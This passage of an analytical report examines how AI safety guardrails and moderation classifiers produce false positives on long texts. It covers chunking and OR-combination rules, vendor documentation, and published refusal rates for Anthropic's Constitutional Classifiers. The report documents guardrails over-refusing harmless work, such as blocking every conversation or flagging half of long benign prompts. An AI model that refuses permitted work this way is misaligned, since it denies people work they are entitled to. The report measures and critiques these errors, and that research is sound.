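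That last result is strange, because the network ranked every harmful test conversation above every harmless one. Mishra and colleagues explain that its scores had collapsed into a narrow band near 1. Even so, with a perfect ranking, some threshold would have made no errors. Perhaps the validation scores were slightly different, or rounding moved the threshold below the whole band, much as rounding admitted tied runs in the tests on AI agents. Either way, a team that looked only at the ranking would have deployed a guardrail that blocks every conversation.

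Mishra and colleagues then recalibrated the threshold to flag at most 1% of 1,000 harmless conversations from another source, ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with real chatbots and then shared. A version of the network trained to ignore the type of attack still caught every harmful conversation in the test set, which by then covered five types of attack instead of three.

This result may partly reflect the network's ability to tell two datasets apart, because the harmful conversations follow the benchmark's templates and the ShareGPT ones don't. The harmless twins are a much harder test. On the original benchmark, the same kind of network flagged 29% of them at the threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful conversations. A threshold that catches all the harmful ones would probably flag many twins too. Mishra and colleagues also describe filtering ShareGPT for unsafe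 keywords. If the calibration conversations went through that filter, it would have removed many discussions of crime fiction, and the 1% limit would not apply to people like the novelist.

In some cases, no threshold could have worked. One type of attack in the benchmark collects harmless facts about a private person until they add up to a profile. Its harmless counterparts ask about famous people such as Marie Curie and mention more names and places than the attacks do. The weighted sum therefore had an AUROC of 0.159 on this type, far worse than guessing. The signal for topic drift had an AUROC of zero, so any threshold low enough to catch one attack would have flagged every harmless counterpart. Recalibrating could bring the false positive rate down to its target, but only by missing the attacks.

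New data can also make a model worse at ranking harmful conversations above harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 separated the benchmark's harmful and harmless conversations almost perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.695 on a test with 750 attacks written by people and 222 real harmless conversations. Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997, and the researchers' own network, trained only on the synthetic benchmark, reached 0.919. A new threshold was enough after the model updates because they had mostly moved scores without reordering them. For Llama Guard 3, a new threshold could restore the false positive rate on the human-written conversations but not the recall.

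Conversation length can make a calibration set misleading even if the topics match. In CoSafe, a collection of attacks on chatbots, every conversation that Mishra and colleagues class as harmful has three user turns and all the others have one, so a program that only counts turns can separate the two groups perfectly. Calibrating a guardrail on the single-turn conversations would make its threshold too low for longer ones. If it flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one turn in 7.7% of harmless eight-turn conversations.

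## What documentation and error reports from released systems show

Whether false positives accumulate in a released system depends partly on who splits a long text and who combines the results. Some vendors do both, while others return scores or severity levels and leave the rest to the developer.

### Who splits and who combines

SusFactor, a classifier from the AI security vendor 0DIN, detects prompts that try to override a model's instructions. According to Mozilla.ai's *SusFactor*, which documents a programming interface to the classifier, the software splits any text longer than 510 tokens into 510-token chunks, each overlapping the last by 50 tokens. It scores the chunks separately and applies a plain OR rule, flagging the whole text if any chunk scores at least 0.5. The novelist's chapter, at roughly 6,500 tokens, would get about 15 checks. The default threshold is the same for one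 chunk as for 15, so nothing offsets the extra chances of a false positive.

0DIN also offers the classifier as an online service, but doesn't disclose the chunk sizes it uses. The service returns only the highest chunk score, and Mozilla.ai warns that the two versions can give different results on very long texts. A developer using the service could still calibrate a threshold on whole documents, since that requires only each document's highest score, but couldn't measure the false-positive rate per check or see how false flags cluster.

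F5's *Prompt Guard* describes a similar, still experimental detector in the networking company's gateway for AI traffic. By default it splits text into chunks of 512 tokens, each sharing half its tokens with the next. The chapter would get about 25 checks, compared with 13 without overlap, and about 400 at the smallest permitted chunk size of 32 tokens. F5 doesn't state how it combines the chunks' results, but it says the overlap lets a second chunk capture an attack that falls on a boundary. That makes most sense if one flagged chunk is enough to flag the whole text. F5's advice on chunk size covers memory, speed and lost context, but not false positives.

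Meta leaves it to developers to split long prompts into segments. It recommends scanning the segments in parallel to find violations anywhere in the prompt, which amounts to the OR rule. It doesn't suggest a stricter threshold for prompts with more segments.

According to Microsoft's *Text Operations*, its text analysis service accepts at most 10,000 characters per request, so a developer would have to send the chapter in at least three parts and combine the results. The service returns a severity level for each category. The accompanying test tool accepts or rejects the text based on these levels, using limits that the customer sets for each category. For the language models it hosts, Microsoft applies the filter itself and returns an error if a prompt reaches a filtered severity in any filtered category.

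OpenAI gives no rule for splitting long texts. The overall flag in its moderation results is true if any of the thirteen category flags is true, so it applies the OR rule across labels. When an answer streams, the scores arrive only after the model has finished, so each answer gets one round of checks instead of one per sentence.

Developers can then add their own checks. An example in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* blocks a text if OpenAI flags it or if its violence score is above 0.5. The second condition can only increase the number of texts blocked.

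Not every service flags a text whenever any one label is true. Inworld's *Moderation* describes a service that returns the same thirteen categories as OpenAI's but sets the overall flag from a separate verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe. A text can therefore have a category marked true and still pass if the verdict is "controversial". At most five of the thirteen categories are distinct labels in practice, because six are always false and two copy others. Every score is 0 or 1, so developers can't adjust a threshold.

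Inworld also shortens long texts without notice, classifying only about 3 kilobytes in total from the beginning and end of each. The novelist's chapter is about 28 kilobytes, so the service would skip the stabbing in segment 14 and return a normal result based on about a tenth of the text. For full coverage, Inworld advises developers to send chunks of about 3 kilobytes. The chapter would then need ten checks, each with its own chance of a false positive.

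### A classifier that flagged half of long harmless prompts

Few vendors publish false positive rates for long texts. One exception is opus-research's *Opus Moderation 2*, the model card (documentation page) of a small open classifier. The classifier has seven toxicity labels and one for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Its developers collected 400 legitimate long prompts from the same forums as real jailbreaks. The jailbreak label flagged 49.5% of them at a threshold of 0.5 and 42.8% at 0.7. The higher threshold cleared only about 27 of the 198 wrongly flagged prompts, so most of the errors had high scores.

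The developers warn that splitting a document into windows makes this worse. Citing the formula for how independent errors accumulate, they conclude that a guardrail that blocks a document when any window is flagged would block an 85-window document "essentially always".

The 49.5% figure doesn't establish this, though it may be true. The formula requires the share of harmless windows that the classifier flags, but 49.5% is the share of whole prompts, apparently each scored in one piece. According to opus-research, the fault is specific to long inputs, and a window is shorter than the prompt it is cut from. If the classifier is reacting to length or layout, its rate per window could be much lower. If errors are independent, a 5% rate per window would block 98.7% of harmless 85-window documents, a 1% rate would block 57%, and a 0.1% rate would block 8%.

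The formula also assumes independent errors, but false positives in the *LongGuard* tests grew more slowly than that assumption implies. Even if the per-window rate were 49.5%, the document-level rate could be anywhere between 49.5% and 100%. The rates also depend on the choice of prompts, because harmless posts from jailbreak forums probably resemble jailbreaks far more than a cookbook does. Running the classifier on every window of the same 400 prompts would measure both rates directly.

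The developers had missed the problem because their original jailbreak test contained 200 harmful prompts and no harmless ones. The classifier caught 99% of the harmful prompts, up from 70% for its predecessor, but a classifier that flagged everything would have caught 100%. Some of the improvement may simply come from flagging more prompts overall, but it is impossible to tell how much because opus-research gives no false positive rate for the predecessor on the 400 long prompts.

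The card includes another false positive test, on harmless phrases that mention harmful things, such as a polite refusal to help with malware. The new classifier flagged none of them. The other models' rates of 6.2% and 12.5% are consistent with a test of as few as 16 phrases. If the test was that small, the new classifier's true false positive rate could still be 17%. Read together, the two results show 99% recall and no false positives, but the recall was measured on jailbreaks and the false positives on an unrelated set of phrases.

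The developers add that the toxicity labels are unaffected, but they give no figures for those labels on long prompts.

### Rates on production traffic

Anthropic has published several rates from live traffic, with different denominators. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrails trained on synthetic examples, which a language model generates from written rules about permitted and prohibited content. A prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. An improved version had a false positive rate of about 1.74% of traffic.

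A version of the guardrail that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, a net increase of 19 refusals that Anthropic describes as not statistically significant. This figure excludes conversations that the guardrail blocked but the model would have refused anyway. Because the guardrail can stop an answer at any token, the figure already includes any false positives that accumulated within these conversations, but it is an average over conversations of all lengths.

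Sharma and colleagues separated single-turn from multi-turn queries when they set the thresholds. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they allowed a false positive rate of up to 5% for single-turn queries and an increase of up to 0.5 percentage points for multi-turn ones. They did not publish the production rate for each group, so readers cannot tell whether longer conversations had more false positives.

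*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The system ran in a shadow deployment, where a guardrail scores live traffic without acting on it. A probe that needs little compute screens every query and sends about 5.5% of them to a second classifier. A weighted combination of the two scores then determines whether to flag the query. About one in 110 of the escalated queries is flagged.

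The probe also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one spurious spike can't flag a whole exchange. Averaging may not be enough for very long inputs, since a probe with a moving average still accumulated false positives in the Google DeepMind tests.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38% and calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.38% is an increase in refusals per conversation and the 0.05% is a rate per query. If every conversation had eight queries, 0.05% per query could mean refusals in up to 0.4% of conversations, about the same as before. The paper also defines the 0.05% as the share of all production queries refused, which includes correct refusals.

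Their own comparison measures every system as a share of queries. The rate was 0.073% for the previous generation, 0.038% and 0.036% for two intermediate designs, and 0.050% for the final system, which is about a third lower than the previous generation. Even this comparison is rough, because the systems guarded different Claude models.

For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reports the rate per session rather than per query. The safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and a less capable model then answers. A session can contain many queries, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% per query. If every session had 100 queries and flags were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would mean that 4.9% of sessions were flagged. The two systems differ in scope, since Fable 5's safeguards also cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and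 attempts to copy the model's abilities.

Rates also differ widely between subjects, which the session average doesn't show. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows that the share of test prompts passed to the weaker model varied by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Without a starting rate, the cut could be, for example, from 2% of sessions to 0.3%, or from 0.2% to 0.03%.

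| System | Published figure | Denominator | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype | about 44% | Claude.ai traffic, unit unspecified | refusals |
| Improved version | about 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic, unit unspecified | false positives |
| Chemical weapons version | +0.38 points | 5,000 conversations | added refusals |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* system | 0.05% | queries | all flags, right or wrong |
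| Fable 5 at launch | under 5% | sessions | all triggers, right or wrong |
| Fable 5 after the August update | 85% fewer | earlier biology fallbacks | all biology fallbacks |

None of these is a rate per user, so they can't show how often a person who writes about sensitive subjects every day gets blocked.

OpenAI's June 2026 information sheet doesn't give a false positive rate for the service in production. OpenAI reports ranking scores for each label, but these don't determine how many harmless texts the service flags at its own thresholds. The public test sets include tweets and Reddit comments, so they probably contain few chapter-length texts.

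### Complaints and averages

User complaints can show that an error happens, but not how often. In *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone building a support bot in Brazil describes a customer's message about a time clock that had failed to register some employees. The moderation API flagged the message with a violence score of 35.6%, probably because the Portuguese verb for clocking in also means "to beat". Another developer reports a score of 35% for "respond in the style of the simpsons".

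Each text is a single sentence, so splitting text into segments can't explain these errors, but they do show the effect of the combination rule. The first developer had been blocking anything flagged and switched to blocking only scores above 50%, which lets the time clock message through. A reply suggests blocking a message only when OpenAI's older text model also flags it. That would have let the time clock message through too, since the older model hadn't flagged it.

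Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, confirms that the default filters can sometimes block legitimate inputs but, again, gives no rate. Nobody counts the harmless texts that pass, and users who rephrase a blocked message may never complain.

An average false positive rate can be low even when the rate on long texts is high. If 1% of harmless queries are long, an overall rate of 0.05%, like the one Cunningham and colleagues report, could mean 0.03% on short queries and 2% on long ones. An average over labels can likewise be low even when one label has a high rate.

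### Figures that would reveal accumulation

To let outsiders see whether false positives accumulate, an operator would have to publish:

1. The unit it counts (request, answer, conversation or user), the dates, and the number of units.
2. The segment size, overlap, labels, thresholds and combination rule, including any second stage.
3. The document-level false positive rate for each range of lengths, after people have reviewed the flags.
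4. The per-check false positive rate for each label, on the same texts and at the same thresholds.
5. The average number of false flags on a wrongly flagged document, and how often each pair of labels errs on the same document.
6. The share of users who have at least one harmless text blocked in a month.
7. Recall for each range of lengths, since a guardrail that overlooks most of a long text will also have few false positives.

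The third and fourth figures would be enough to calculate the effective number of checks at each length if the labels had similar error rates.

An operator may have data on its false positives that it does not publish. In its May 2025 report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic calls false positives inevitable and expects them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It gives no figure but says that monitoring allows it to identify their rate.

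Estimating the false positive rate does not require a large review. When harm is rare, nearly all traffic is harmless, so people have to read only the flagged texts. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a million queries produce about 500 false positives. Under the OR rule, every false flag is in a flagged document, so reviewers can use the same texts to count the false flags from each check. The count is incomplete for a streaming guardrail that stops at the first flag, because it never scores the rest of the text. Its operator would have to run it in shadow mode to count later flags.
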